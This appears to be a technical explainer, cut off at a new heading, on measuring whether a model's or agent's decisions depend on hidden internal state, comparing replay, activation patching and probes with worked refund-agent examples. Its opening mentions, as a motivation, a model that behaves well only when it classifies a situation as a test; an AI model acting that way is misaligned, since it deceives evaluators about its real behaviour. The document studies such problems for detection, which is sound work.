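# Measuring how much a model's decision depends on its internal state: replay, activation patching and probes

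## What it means for a decision to depend on a hidden variable

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. People use such models to answer questions and, increasingly, to run agents, which are programs in which the model's output triggers actions such as sending an email or issuing a refund. Between input and output, the network computes many intermediate quantities, most of which never appear in the output. A hidden variable is a quantity that the model computes or carries internally and that its output need not show. For example, a model may have settled on an answer before it writes any reasoning, or classed a request as a test, without mentioning either in its text.

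An engineer investigating why an agent paid a refund it should have refused may need to know whether the payment depended on a hidden variable. An evaluator may need to know the same thing if they suspect that a model behaves well only when it has classified the situation as a test. Researchers have three main ways to find out. They can replay a recorded run with something changed, overwrite the network's internal numbers while it runs (activation patching), or train a small classifier, called a probe, to read the variable from those numbers. Each method can miss a real effect for different reasons, so it helps to define "depends on" precisely before measuring it.

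### From text to decision

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, these vectors pass through a stack of layers. Attention moves information between positions in the text, for instance from a name early in the prompt to the place where the model needs it. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position on its own. Both add to the vector and never replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update for one layer, leaving out a rescaling step, in a form that comes down to:

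h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Researchers call the running sum h the residual stream. An activation is any intermediate vector that the network computes, whether the running sum or what one component adds to it. If the network carries a hidden variable, it does so in its activations, as a single number or as a pattern across many numbers.

The network uses the vector at the last position to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If there are only two candidate tokens, the probability of the first is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is its logit minus the second token's. This probability is 88% when d is 2, 73% when d is 1 and 50% when d is 0. The program draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. A decision can be one token ("yes" or "no")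 or several, as when an agent calls a tool. The tool's result is then added to the text too. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) represents an agent's run as a chain of such steps. At step k, the model receives a state s_k (its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the full message history), draws an action a_k and gets back a result o_k. The run ends with an outcome score y between 0 and 1.

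In an ordinary transformer, the weights and the text so far determine every activation. Sampling tokens is the only source of randomness, except on hosted models, where Shah notes that the same text can give slightly different sums depending on what else the server is processing. Restoring the exact text therefore restores the hidden state, to within those small numerical differences. Changing a hidden variable requires either changing the text or intervening inside the network.

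Some agents have separate memory. Recurrent networks carry a memory vector from one step to the next, and some language-model agents keep notes in a file or database outside the text. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) describes the general case, in which the memory m_t depends on the previous memory and the new observation, and the action depends on m_t. A recording of such an agent must include its memory, because restoring only the latest observation does not restore the agent.

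### Dependence as the result of an intervention

Watching a system, however long, may not show what its decisions depend on. Déletang and colleagues at DeepMind built an example of this with small agents in grid worlds. An agent starts at one end of a wide corridor, where the floor is either grass or sand. The floor type indicates which end of a crossing further on holds a reward, but the agent sees only one tile around itself, so the cue is out of sight by the time it must turn. The researchers compared an agent that had an internal memory layer with one that had none. The agent with memory went to the correct end 99.6% of the time for either cue, and the agent without it still did so 99.0% of the time for one cue and 97.7% for the other.

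The researchers then pushed each agent to the opposite wall partway along the corridor. The agent with memory still reached the correct end in 99.6% of runs. The other agent's success fell to 10.7% for one cue and 0.4% for the other, because it had been walking along the wall on the reward's side and using its position as a record of the cue. The push changed the agent's position but not its memory, so the conclusion that the first agent relied on memory rests on ruling out any other way it could have carried the cue. The simulator also lets an analyst rewind a run to any step and write a new value into the memory state, but the six experiments changed only the environment or the behaviour.

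The formal framework for this is the structural causal model, which McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) set out for neural networks in *The Hydra Effect*. Some variables are set from outside, such as a language model's input text. The others, the activations and logits, are each computed by a function of the variables before them. An intervention, written do(Z = z′), replaces the function that computes Z with the constant z′ and leaves every other function unchanged, so it affects variables downstream of Z but not upstream. The network's wiring is the causal graph, so the analyst knows the graph down to the individual parameter, whereas an epidemiologist has to guess at it. For an agent that draws its actions at random, the analyst adds the random draws to the outside variables. Déletang and colleagues write the action as A(m_t, ω), where ω is the random seed. With ω fixed, the run is deterministic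 and the analyst can branch it.

In a given run, called the factual run, the decision depends on Z if setting Z to some other value z′, written do(Z = z′), would change the decision or its probability.

Conditioning on Z is different from setting it. In another of the DeepMind mazes, an agent went left 99.6% of the time when the reward was on the left. But the reward's position always went together with the type of floor. When the researchers set the position independently of the floor, the agent went left 53.6% of the time with the reward on the left, because it had been following the floor.

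### Total, direct and indirect effects

Suppose an agent handles refund requests. Early in its computation, it determines whether the customer is within the return period, but this finding stays hidden. It then writes a short note recommending for or against payment, and then pays or refuses. The finding and the note are each 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and the note always follows the finding. The logit of "pay" minus the logit of "refuse" is −1 + (finding) + 2 × (note). These numbers are invented, but any real analysis needs the four runs below.

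| Run | Finding | Note | Lead of "pay" | Chance of paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual run | 1 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| Set the finding to 0, let the note follow | 0 | 0 | −1 | 27% |
| Set the finding to 0, hold the note | 0 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Keep the finding, set the note to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The total effect of changing the finding, with later steps free to respond, is −3 logits, which lowers the chance of paying by 61 percentage points. The direct effect, measured with the later steps held at their factual values, is −1 logit, or 15 points. To measure the indirect effect, the analyst leaves the finding unchanged and gives the note the value it would have had if the finding had changed. This effect is −2 logits, or 38 points.

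The direct and indirect effects add up to the total in logits, but in probabilities they account for only 53 of the 61 percentage points. The other 8 come from an interaction, an effect that appears only when the direct and indirect paths change together. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) gives the general identity, in which the total effect is the sum of a pure direct effect, a pure indirect effect and an interaction term. A claim such as "a quarter of the effect is direct" therefore means little without a stated scale.

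The total effect is the right measure of whether the finding mattered at all. The direct effect is the right measure of whether someone who reads the note has seen everything that drove the payment, because it is the part of the finding's influence that does not pass through the note.

A variable can also have a strong effect along one route when its total effect is near zero. In a further experiment by Déletang and colleagues, a reward lies behind a door that is sometimes closed, and a key lies in the room. One agent collected the reward in 99.5% of runs with the door open and 96.0% with it closed. The difference is small because the closed door both blocks the way and leads the agent to fetch the key, and these two effects nearly cancel. The researchers isolated the route through the key by chaining two interventions. Forcing the agent to take the key gave a 97.9% chance of reward, and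 forcing it to leave the key gave 49.7%. The agent took the key 99.8% of the time when they closed the door and 51.3% when they opened it. Weighting the reward rates by these probabilities gives 97.8% for the closed door and 74.4% for the open one, an effect of 23 points through the key alone. For a second agent, which fetched the key regardless of the door, the same calculation gave about a tenth of a point.

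### What each method changes and what it holds fixed

Replay restores a recorded run to the point just before a chosen step, changes or resamples that step, and lets the same model continue. Everything before the step stays as recorded, and everything after it can differ. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) re-executes every recorded action and checks that each observation is byte-for-byte identical before changing anything. As a placebo, it also replays the agent's original action in the same way. Because the model samples the later steps again, replay measures a total effect, as Shah points out. Isolating a direct effect would require the same random draws in both branches (common random numbers), which is hard once the two texts diverge. In an ordinary transformer, replay reaches a hidden variable only through the text, so it can test a step cleanly but can test the variable behind it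 only as far as the new text changes that variable.

Activation patching keeps the text and weights fixed and replaces one activation with its value from a run on a different text. In the example that *PatchLens* (2026) uses for non-specialists, the researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces one activation with its saved value. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two texts.

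To build a probe, a researcher collects activations from many texts for which the variable's value is known, trains a small classifier to predict that value from the activations, and tests it on held-out texts. Because probing does not intervene in the model's run, it cannot by itself show dependence in the sense defined above.

### Readable, used, and held where

Whether a variable can be read from some part of a system, whether the decision uses it, and where the system holds it are separate questions, though people often confuse them. The corridor experiment shows the difference. Midway along the corridor, you could tell the floor type from either agent's position with near-perfect accuracy. After seeing grass, the agent with memory was on the left in 98.4% of runs, and the agent without memory in 99.1%. But only the agent without memory was using its position to decide, while the other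 held the cue in its internal state.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the same split inside a single image model they trained to count shapes. The model divides the image into patches, each with its own activation, and has an extra position, the CLS token, that gathers information about the whole image. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from the patches that contained objects with more than 90% accuracy, yet patching those activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse on the same patches, but patching one of their activations from a two-object image into a one-object image flipped the answer from 1 to 2. A probe could also read the count from the CLS token by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

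Some of this follows from the architecture. A standard image model of this kind takes its answer from the CLS token, so an object patch in the late layers has little or no way left to affect the output, however much a probe can read there. Similarly, in the last layer of a language model, an activation at an earlier position can no longer affect the token the model is about to produce. The middle-layer result is more worrying for anyone who relies on probes, because there the activation mattered and the probe read it poorly. That result comes from one small model and synthetic images, with 20 pairs of images in the patching experiments, so it shows that the mismatch can happen but not how often.

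Language models show at least the first kind of mismatch. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether simple linear methods could recover which category a concept belongs to, and whether the directions those methods found controlled the model's word predictions. The methods could recover the relation in all four models, but in Qwen3 14B the directions had weak control over the output even though accuracy was often reasonable. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces the general warning to work on amnesic probing, a method that removes the information a probe reads and then measures the model's behaviour. That work found that a probe's accuracy need not track how much the information matters for the task.

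A successful patch shows that the relevant information passed through a site, which may be one of several. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that an activation from a late layer has already received the output of every earlier one, so patching it can restore a behaviour without revealing where the variable arose. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a patch can fail because the patched value does not fit its new context, because a redundant circuit does the same job, or because the variable sits in a larger subspace of which the patch moved only a part. *PatchLens* is therefore mistaken in claiming that an unchanged output means the information was encoded elsewhere.

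### Necessary or sufficient

Barez and colleagues define a component as necessary for a behaviour if removing the component makes the behaviour disappear, and as sufficient if the behaviour occurs with only that component active. Patching has a corresponding test for each. Noising puts an activation from a corrupted run into a clean run to test whether the original value was necessary to keep the behaviour. Denoising puts an activation from a clean run into a corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

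Testing one variable at a time can miss variables that a decision depends on. For example, a refund agent might refuse if the return period has passed or the account carries a fraud warning. When both are true, corrupting either one alone doesn't change the refusal, so a necessity test detects neither variable, although each is sufficient for refusal. Another agent might pay only if the customer is within the return period and has a receipt. When both conditions are false, restoring either one alone doesn't lead to payment, so a sufficiency test detects neither, although each is necessary for payment. Real networks contain both arrangements, and some also compensate when a component drops out, which researchers call self-repair.

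A single test in one direction can therefore find no effect purely because of how the causes are logically related. When either of two causes may be enough to produce the decision, the analyst has to change both at once or test for sufficiency.

### One decision or many

Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) distinguishes the effect in a particular situation from the average effect over a population, and the two can be completely different. Suppose that, in 100 decisions, setting a hidden variable to "no" turns 15 payments into refusals and 15 refusals into payments. The average effect on the payment rate is zero, even though 30 decisions depended on the variable. Vaidvanathan and colleagues cite a similar medical case, in which alcohol made one infection more likely in younger people and less likely in older people.

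When a decision involves chance, whether a hidden variable changed the outcome of a single run can depend on the random draw. Suppose the refund agent's program draws a number between 0 and 1 and pays if it falls below the probability of payment. In the factual run that probability was 0.88, and the agent paid. If the finding had been "no" and the note had been allowed to change with it, the probability would have been 0.27. The agent would then still have paid on a draw of 0.20, but not on a draw of 0.50. Without a record of the draw, we can only say that 69% of such payments (61 of every 88) would have become refusals.

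Some methods use a looser standard. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step in a failed run, executes the later steps again, and counts the step as responsible if at least one of several replacements turns failure into success. This is suitable for finding a repair, but measuring dependence also requires a control. If the run would recover 10% of the time anyway, five independent attempts would produce at least one success 41% of the time even if the replacements had no effect. Averages are limited in a different way. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that a patching result is established only for the set of prompts used in the experiment.

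### How a real effect goes missing

A false negative is a finding of no effect when the decision does depend on the variable. A method's sensitivity is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size when that effect exists. The definition includes the size because a method that almost never misses a large effect may nearly always miss a small one.

In the refund agent example, suppose an analyst compares 20 runs as recorded with 20 in which the finding is set to "no", using a significance test at the 5% level. By the normal approximation, the test detects the total effect of 61 points more than 99% of the time. If the analyst holds the note fixed, only the direct effect of 15 points remains, and the test detects it about 23% of the time. When the test misses it, an incautious analyst would conclude that the finding influences payment only through the note. Detecting the direct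 effect 80% of the time takes about 105 runs in each group.

More runs reduce only the false negatives caused by noise. If the analyst corrupts one of two redundant causes, patches a layer that no longer holds the information, or averages over cases whose effects cancel out, the effect being estimated really is zero or close to it, and more runs will only make the estimate more precise.

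## Replaying a recorded run and estimating a step's effect

An analyst can estimate a step's effect on the outcome by replaying the run from that step several times and comparing the outcomes. The comparison depends on each replay starting in the same state the original run was in at that step. If a database row differs, for example, that difference alone may change the outcome, or the extra variation may hide a real effect.

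### What the recording must contain

For an ordinary transformer, restoring the exact text restores the hidden state. The agent's surroundings take more work, because tools read and write databases and files. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), which studies failures in systems of several cooperating agents, gives four conditions for reconstructing the recorded steps:

- The task, starting state, code and configuration stay fixed.
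- The software around the model does the same thing whenever it receives the same state and input.
- The recording includes every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the state.
- Before returning a recorded result, the replay program checks that the agent is making the request that originally produced it.

The model and the outside services don't have to be deterministic for this, because their outputs come from the recording.

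After the changed step, the agent may make calls that aren't in the recording, such as looking up a different order. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a stored list of tool responses is useless for such calls. The analyst needs a frozen copy of the environment that can respond to new calls, or at least a stated rule for calls that match nothing. The analyst can call the live tools again, but a difference in outcome may then come from a changed response, such as a new stock level, rather than the changed step. Tools that act on the world add another problem, since replaying a refund could pay the customer twice. Shah avoids this by using simulated tools.

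Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, works backwards from the calculations an analyst would want to make and lists what the log must hold for each. The main items are these:

| What to record | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| The order of the steps, and which earlier output each one used | It defines the part of the run to restore |
| The type of each step (model call, tool call, memory read and so on) | Different types allow different changes |
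| The full input and output of each step | The analyst compares replacements with the original output |
| The rule that scores the outcome, with no model call in it | A model acting as judge would add its own randomness to every estimate |
| The key that generated each random draw | The analyst can then reuse the original noise |
| The model's probabilities at each draw | They allow the closest possible matching of noise between two branches |
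| Model version, software and hardware | They help separate the agent's behaviour from the server's |
| Whether each tool is safe to run again | The replay program must refuse to repeat a harmful action |
| The outside data each tool read, and when | Both branches must face the same world |

The probabilities take the most storage. The random keys are easy to record if the developer plans for them, but nobody can add them to a log afterwards. Few logs are likely to meet this standard unless they were designed to. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems, such as those that score credit, to keep automatic logs. On Mahale's reading, however, it prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification.

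### Checking the restoration

ReplayRCA checks replays strictly, by comparing observations byte for byte. *The Replay Gap* (2026), which examines the effects of swapping an agent's model partway through a run, uses a looser check. It compares return codes, which indicate whether a command succeeded. Only one of 11,702 replayed actions gave a different code, and 707 of 708 branches matched throughout. That is reassuring, though a command can succeed both times and still print different output.

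Identical observations don't prove that the state was fully restored. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, made 284 replays of 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. They found four cases in which the outputs and the final verdict matched but the stored data did not. In one of them, the same call returned the same response in both runs but changed the database differently. The difference went away when both runs used the same state of Python's random number generator.

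A mismatch like this does not change the model's hidden state at the restored step, but it can change what a tool returns ten steps later. It is therefore worth comparing the databases as well as the transcripts, and saving the state of every random number generator in the environment.

### Why temperature zero with a fixed seed is not enough

Before turning logits into probabilities, the program divides them by a number called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, and at zero the program takes the token with the highest logit. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers used to sample tokens. With temperature zero and a fixed seed, the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

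On ordinary servers, rerunning a prompt at temperature zero does not reliably reproduce the same text. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* tested this with a large open model, Qwen3-235B, generating 1,000 completions of 1,000 tokens each from the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The result was 80 different texts. All the completions matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". They diverged further after that, and the most common text appeared only 78 times. Two completions chosen at random would therefore be identical less than 8% of the time.

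Thinking Machines traced the differences between replays to changes in batch size, rather than to parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order, which is the common explanation. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers for each request. That order matters because computers round after each addition: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference in the sums can decide between them, and everything after that token may differ.

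The researchers then rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 completions were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard one. That slowdown is acceptable for someone who runs the model themselves, but a customer of a hosted model can't install the new routines. They also give identical results only while the hardware and software stay the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the graphics processors can also change responses, and that reasoning models are especially affected because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought. Shah found that a local model handling one request at a time with a fixed seed replays exactly, and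 notes that some current frontier models don't accept a temperature setting.

### The noise floor

Replays often can't repeat a run exactly, so the analyst has to measure how much they differ when nothing has been changed. One measure is the action-match rate, the share of steps at which the model, starting from the recorded state, produces the recorded action again. Shah reports this rate with each replay and does not claim exact reproduction. Replays can drift a lot even when the rate looks high. If each action matches 97% of the time, all the actions in a 20-step continuation match only 54% of the time.

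The noise floor is the variation, in actions or outcomes, between restored runs that continue with nothing changed. *The Replay Gap* measured it by letting some restored runs continue with the same model. It scored how far the later actions departed from the original run, from 0 for identical sequences to 1 for entirely different ones. The larger model's unchanged runs averaged between 0.09 and 0.27, depending on the tasks and on how early the branch began. The smaller model's averaged between 0.47 and 0.72. Swapping the model gave scores between 0.58 and 0.95, always higher than the matching unchanged runs. But a score of 0.6 after changing an early step in the smaller model's run would be within that model's normal variation.

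Mahale proposes not reporting any effect smaller than the measured floor. This is sensible for a single replay but seems too strict for averages, because enough replays with and without the change can reveal a shift much smaller than the variation between individual runs, provided both sets ran under the same server conditions.

### Five ways to change a step

Shah's Causal Agent Replay offers five operations on a restored run:

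- **Resample:** draw the action again from the same model in the same state.
- **Force an action:** put a chosen action in place of the recorded one.
- **Replace an observation:** change what a tool returned.
- **Edit the context:** change the message history.
- **Change the policy:** use a different model from that step onwards.

The choice among these methods matters a great deal when studying a hidden variable. Resampling leaves the earlier text as it was, so any variable the model computed from that text keeps its value and only the action can change. Replacing an observation or editing the history can change the variable itself. For instance, an analyst could flip the refund agent's finding about the return period by replacing the order record with one that shows an older purchase. The measured effect is then that of changing the purchase date. It can be attributed to the finding only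 if the date has no other influence on the decision, which replay can't establish.

For a basic estimate of step k's effect, Shah keeps the earlier steps as recorded, resamples step k and runs the agent forward many times, then compares the share of bad outcomes with the recorded outcome. Because the later steps also run again, an irrelevant early step can show a large effect just because the important step may come out differently the second time. Shah therefore looks for a point of commitment, the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Resampling any step after that point no longer prevents the bad outcome. In a simulated three-step run whose middle step decided the outcome, this rule identified the middle step.

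### A four-step chain with a known answer

Mahale built a small artificial run that shows what can go wrong with this kind of estimate. Each step produces a 0 or a 1:

- Step 0 is a fair coin toss that affects nothing.
- Step 1, the retrieval, is also a fair coin toss, and it is the decisive step.
- Step 2 is another coin toss that affects nothing.
- Step 3, the execution, copies the retrieval if a random number u between 0 and 1 is below q = 0.9, and otherwise does the opposite.

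The outcome is w × retrieval + (1 − w) × execution, with w = 0.5. In the factual run, the values of the four steps were 0, 1, 1 and 1, and u was 0.770, so the outcome was 1.

Suppose the analyst redraws a step and lets all later steps use fresh random numbers. Redrawing step 0 also redraws the retrieval, and the average outcome falls to 0.5. Step 0 therefore has an estimated effect of −0.50, even though it affects nothing. Redrawing the retrieval directly gives the same average and the same estimated effect. Mahale proves that the two estimates are equal on every run of this chain, so running more replays can't separate them. This happens because the estimate compares an average with a single recorded outcome. That outcome was as high as it could be, partly by luck, and redoing almost any part of the run brings the outcome back towards the average.

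If the analyst uses common random numbers, the later steps repeat their original draws. Redrawing step 0 then changes nothing else, so its effect is exactly 0. Redrawing the retrieval gives a 0 half the time. The execution copies that 0, because u is still 0.770, and the outcome drops to 0. The average outcome is 0.5, and the effect is still −0.50.

| Step | Fresh noise | Original noise | Later steps pinned |
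|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no influence) | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (retrieval) | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 2 (no influence) | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (execution) | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Reusing the noise also fails on about one run in ten (9.7% of Mahale's 20,000 simulated runs), when u is 0.9 or more and the execution does the opposite of the retrieval. If the retrieval was 1, the execution was 0 and the outcome was 0.5. Changing the retrieval to 0 changes the execution to 1, and the outcome is still 0.5. The estimated effect of the retrieval is therefore exactly zero, the same as for the coin tosses that affect nothing, even though the retrieval is the decisive step.

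The effect is exactly zero only when the two weights are equal, but small nonzero effects are more worrying. If the retrieval's weight were 0.4 and the execution's 0.6, the effect on those unlucky runs would be +0.10, compared with −0.50 on ordinary runs where the retrieval was also 1. An analyst with one recorded run and a noisy outcome could easily mistake the +0.10 for no effect, or for a small effect in the wrong direction.

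Mahale also applied Shah's point-of-commitment rule to 60 simulated runs of the chain, and it picked the execution step every time. Selecting the step with the largest effect under the original noise gave the retrieval step in 52 runs. Both answers are defensible, because the rule finds where the outcome became fixed, while the other method finds which action made the difference. A weakness of the rule is that whether an interval excludes zero depends on how many replays the analyst runs. An effect of 0.05 at the execution step may go unnoticed with 20 replays but move the point of commitment with 2,000.

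### Holding the later steps fixed

The last column of the table shows the direct effect, calculated with every later step held at its recorded action. When the retrieval is redrawn and the execution stays at 1, the average outcome is 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25. The remaining −0.25 of the total effect comes through the execution. On the unlucky runs where the total effect is zero, the direct effect still has a magnitude of 0.25, so calculating both would have shown that the zero was misleading.

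But pinning can create runs that the agent would hardly ever produce. After the retrieval changes from 1 to 0, the execution would still come out as 1 only 10% of the time, or 1% when q is 0.99. Mahale recommends reporting this probability for the replays in which the redrawn step changed. The average over all replays is about 50% for any q, because the high probability in the unchanged replays offsets the low probability in the changed ones.

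In a real agent, pinning means giving the model text that it would rarely have written. Suppose the order record now shows that the return period has passed, but the pinned note still recommends payment. The model's next choice depends partly on how it handles this contradiction, which never arose in the factual run. Mahale advises treating the indirect effect in such cases as a range rather than a precise figure.

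The share of an effect that runs through later steps is misleading when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. This can happen when a retrieved document supports approving a loan but also triggers a warning in a later check. In a version of the chain where the execution counts against the outcome, Mahale gets a total effect of +0.30, a direct effect of −0.10 and an indirect effect of +0.40, so the indirect share is 133%. It is better to report the signed effects themselves.

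### Keeping the same noise

In the chain, only one random number mattered, but a language model uses fresh randomness for every token. The Gumbel-max trick is a convenient way to reuse that randomness. The program adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each token's logit and chooses the token with the largest total. This selects each token with exactly its softmax probability, and the analyst can add the same numbers again after the logits have changed. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the trick because it keeps replays close to the original. For example, suppose the model chose token A when A had a 60% chance and B had 40%. If the change raises A to 70%, the replay chooses A again. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows how to proceed when nobody recorded the random numbers, by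 drawing new ones that are consistent with the tokens the model chose. The new numbers may differ from the originals, so an analyst would want to repeat the calculation with several sets.

Shared noise helps only while both branches face nearly the same choice, which is hard to maintain once the two texts diverge. After one different word, the probabilities for the next token differ. A few words later the texts may be out of step, so that the fiftieth random number picks a word in one branch and part of a tool call in the other. Even for a single token, if 18% of the probability has moved between tokens, the best possible method of sharing noise picks the same token 82% of the time. At that rate, ten tokens in a row would match only 14% of the time. The best method also needs both branches' probabilities at every draw. A simpler method lays the tokens end to end between 0 and 1 and picks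 the one where the random number lands. In Mahale's test, the branches agreed 41% of the time under this method with 32 tokens to choose from, and as little as 0.4% with 100,000, because a change to an early token shifts the boundaries of all the later ones. Mahale used artificial probabilities and has not tried this on a language model. As agreement falls, the estimate drifts back towards the one with fresh noise, which can't be used to distinguish the decisive step from an irrelevant one.

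### Steps that always come out the same

Resampling can't measure a step's effect if the model makes the same choice every time. When Mahale sets q to 1, the execution always copies the retrieval, so redrawing the execution never changes it. Every method in the table then gives it an effect of zero, although it still supplies half the outcome. Analysts can catch this by reporting a change rate next to each effect, which is the share of redraws that produced a different action. If both are zero, the analyst has not tested the step. Here the change rate was 0 for the execution and 0.505 for the retrieval.

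Language models can come close to this. If an agent would repeat the recorded action 99% of the time, there is an 82% chance that 20 redraws will all produce that action. The problem is worst when a hidden variable is most decisive. If the earlier text has already led the model to settle on refusing, it will refuse on every redraw, because redrawing doesn't change that text. Resampling sentences of a model's written reasoning can fail in the same way.

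The analyst then has to force a different action or change the earlier text. Forcing an action guarantees a change, but the run continues from a state the agent almost never reaches on its own. Changing the text is the better test of a hidden variable, though the new text may affect the decision in other ways.

### Steps that act together

Some failures happen only when two steps both go wrong. Shah simulates such a run, in which each step fails 30% of the time when redrawn. Both steps failed in the recorded run. Redrawing the earlier step also redraws the later one, so the chance of a bad outcome falls from 100% to 9%, an effect of 91 percentage points. Redrawing only the later step lowers the chance to 30%, an effect of 70 points. The two effects add up to 161 points, although redrawing both steps lowers the chance by only 91.

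The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, solves this double counting. The analyst starts with all the steps redrawn, then fixes them at their recorded actions one at a time, noting how much each raises the chance of a bad outcome. Fixing the earlier step raises that chance from 9% to 30% if the later step is still redrawn, and from 30% to 100% if the later step is already fixed. The earlier step's share is the average of these increases, 21 and 70 points, which is 45.5 points. The later step gets the same share. Shah's program estimated 44 and 45 points for the two steps, and about zero for a third step that had no influence.

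The method also finds redundant causes. If either of two failures would have spoiled the run on its own, redrawing only the later step has no effect, but each failure has a Shapley value of 24.5 points.

This method requires many replays. A run of 20 steps has more than a million combinations of fixed and redrawn steps, so the program samples step orders at random within a set budget. When a combination comes up again, the program reruns it, because reusing the stored result would make the confidence intervals too narrow. Fixing a late step while redrawing an early one can also produce the same kind of implausible run as pinning.

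### Comparing with a placebo

Canale and Soulis account for luck more simply. In ReplayRCA's post-hoc track, a model reads the full record of a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The program applies the replacement and lets the original agent continue five times. It also runs five placebo continuations from the same step. The score is the success rate after the replacement minus the success rate after the placebo. Both rates include any effect of restarting the agent and any chance that it would have recovered anyway.

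The same comparison corrects the fresh-noise estimate in Mahale's chain. Keeping the retrieval at 1 and redrawing the execution gives an average outcome of 0.95, while redrawing the retrieval gives 0.50, so the retrieval's effect relative to the placebo is −0.45. The effect of step 0 is 0 because both averages are 0.50, and the effect of step 2 is also 0. The retrieval's estimated effect is still −0.45 on the unlucky runs where reusing the noise gave zero. The placebo comparison doesn't require recorded random numbers, but it estimates the action's average effect from that point on, not its effect in this run with its particular luck. It can also miss a step whose effects through two routes cancel on average. If the retrieval raised the outcome with weight 4/9 and the execution lowered it with weight 5/9, changing the retrieval would not change the average.

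A placebo is most useful when the failure is stable. Canale and Soulis used a simulated retailer's back office, where agents handled refunds, recalls and stock corrections. They kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three independent attempts, which left 78 failures. For each one, they replayed the agent's own action five times at the first irreversible step, such as a refund or an email. They then kept the 62 failures in which the agent recovered in at most one of the five replays. These had an average recovery rate of 3.5%.

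The placebo was still necessary after that calibration. When the researchers restarted the same 62 runs from random steps with the original action, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Measured against a placebo at the same step, the effect was −0.6 points, close to the expected zero. The chance of recovery evidently depends on where the run restarts, so a rate measured at one step can't be used as the baseline for another. In one failed run, the placebo succeeded in 3 of 5 continuations from step 42 and 1 of 5 from step 43. That gap could be chance, because the standard error of a difference between two sets of five can reach 32 points. The scores are therefore more informative as averages over the 62 failures than for any single failure.

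Grok 4.7, the best of the 13 models tested, raised the success rate by 51.3 points. By comparison, rerunning failed systems without guidance repaired 6.90% of failures in *Repair or Resample?*, according to Canale and Soulis.

A successful repair does not identify the root cause. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, an analyst can fix the run at either point. A failed repair does not rule out the corrected step as a cause either. All 13 models failed to repair the same 5 of the 62 failures, and Canale and Soulis point out that some failures combine several independent mistakes. Correcting only one of them may then have no visible effect.

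### Deleting something the agent read

Replays can also test whether a decision depended on a particular piece of information. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) did this with an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia up to four times. They deleted each passage the agent had read, one at a time, and reran the agent from the same step. They then compared the new run with the original on the quality of the answer, the quality of the next search and the number of searches. One question asked for the party of Hawaii's sixth governor. An early passage named her as Linda Lingle but didn't give her party. A model given only that passage couldn't answer the question, but the agent needed the name for its next search.

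Across 23,322 deletions, the measured effect of a passage had almost no relation to how much it helped a model that read it alone (a rank correlation of −0.026). The researchers classed 35.7% of the passages as useless alone but helpful to the agent. They acknowledge that this figure adds little to the correlation, because two unrelated measures would have produced 35.6%, given that few passages helped a model on their own and about 37% helped the agent.

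The median effect was exactly zero on all three measures. Some of those passages were surely irrelevant, but others may have repeated what the remaining nine already provided. Deleting one passage at a time can't distinguish irrelevant passages from redundant ones.

The non-zero effects are also hard to interpret. On average, deletions improved answers slightly, by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the scores of individual answers changed a lot in both directions. This could mean that some passages help and others mislead, or that any small change to the prompt makes this agent take different steps. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared each deletion with the original run at temperature zero, and they acknowledge that the model was only approximately deterministic. Replaying runs with nothing deleted would help by measuring the noise floor, and replaying them with a harmless edit, such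 as swapping the order of two passages, would provide a placebo control.

### Randomising during live runs

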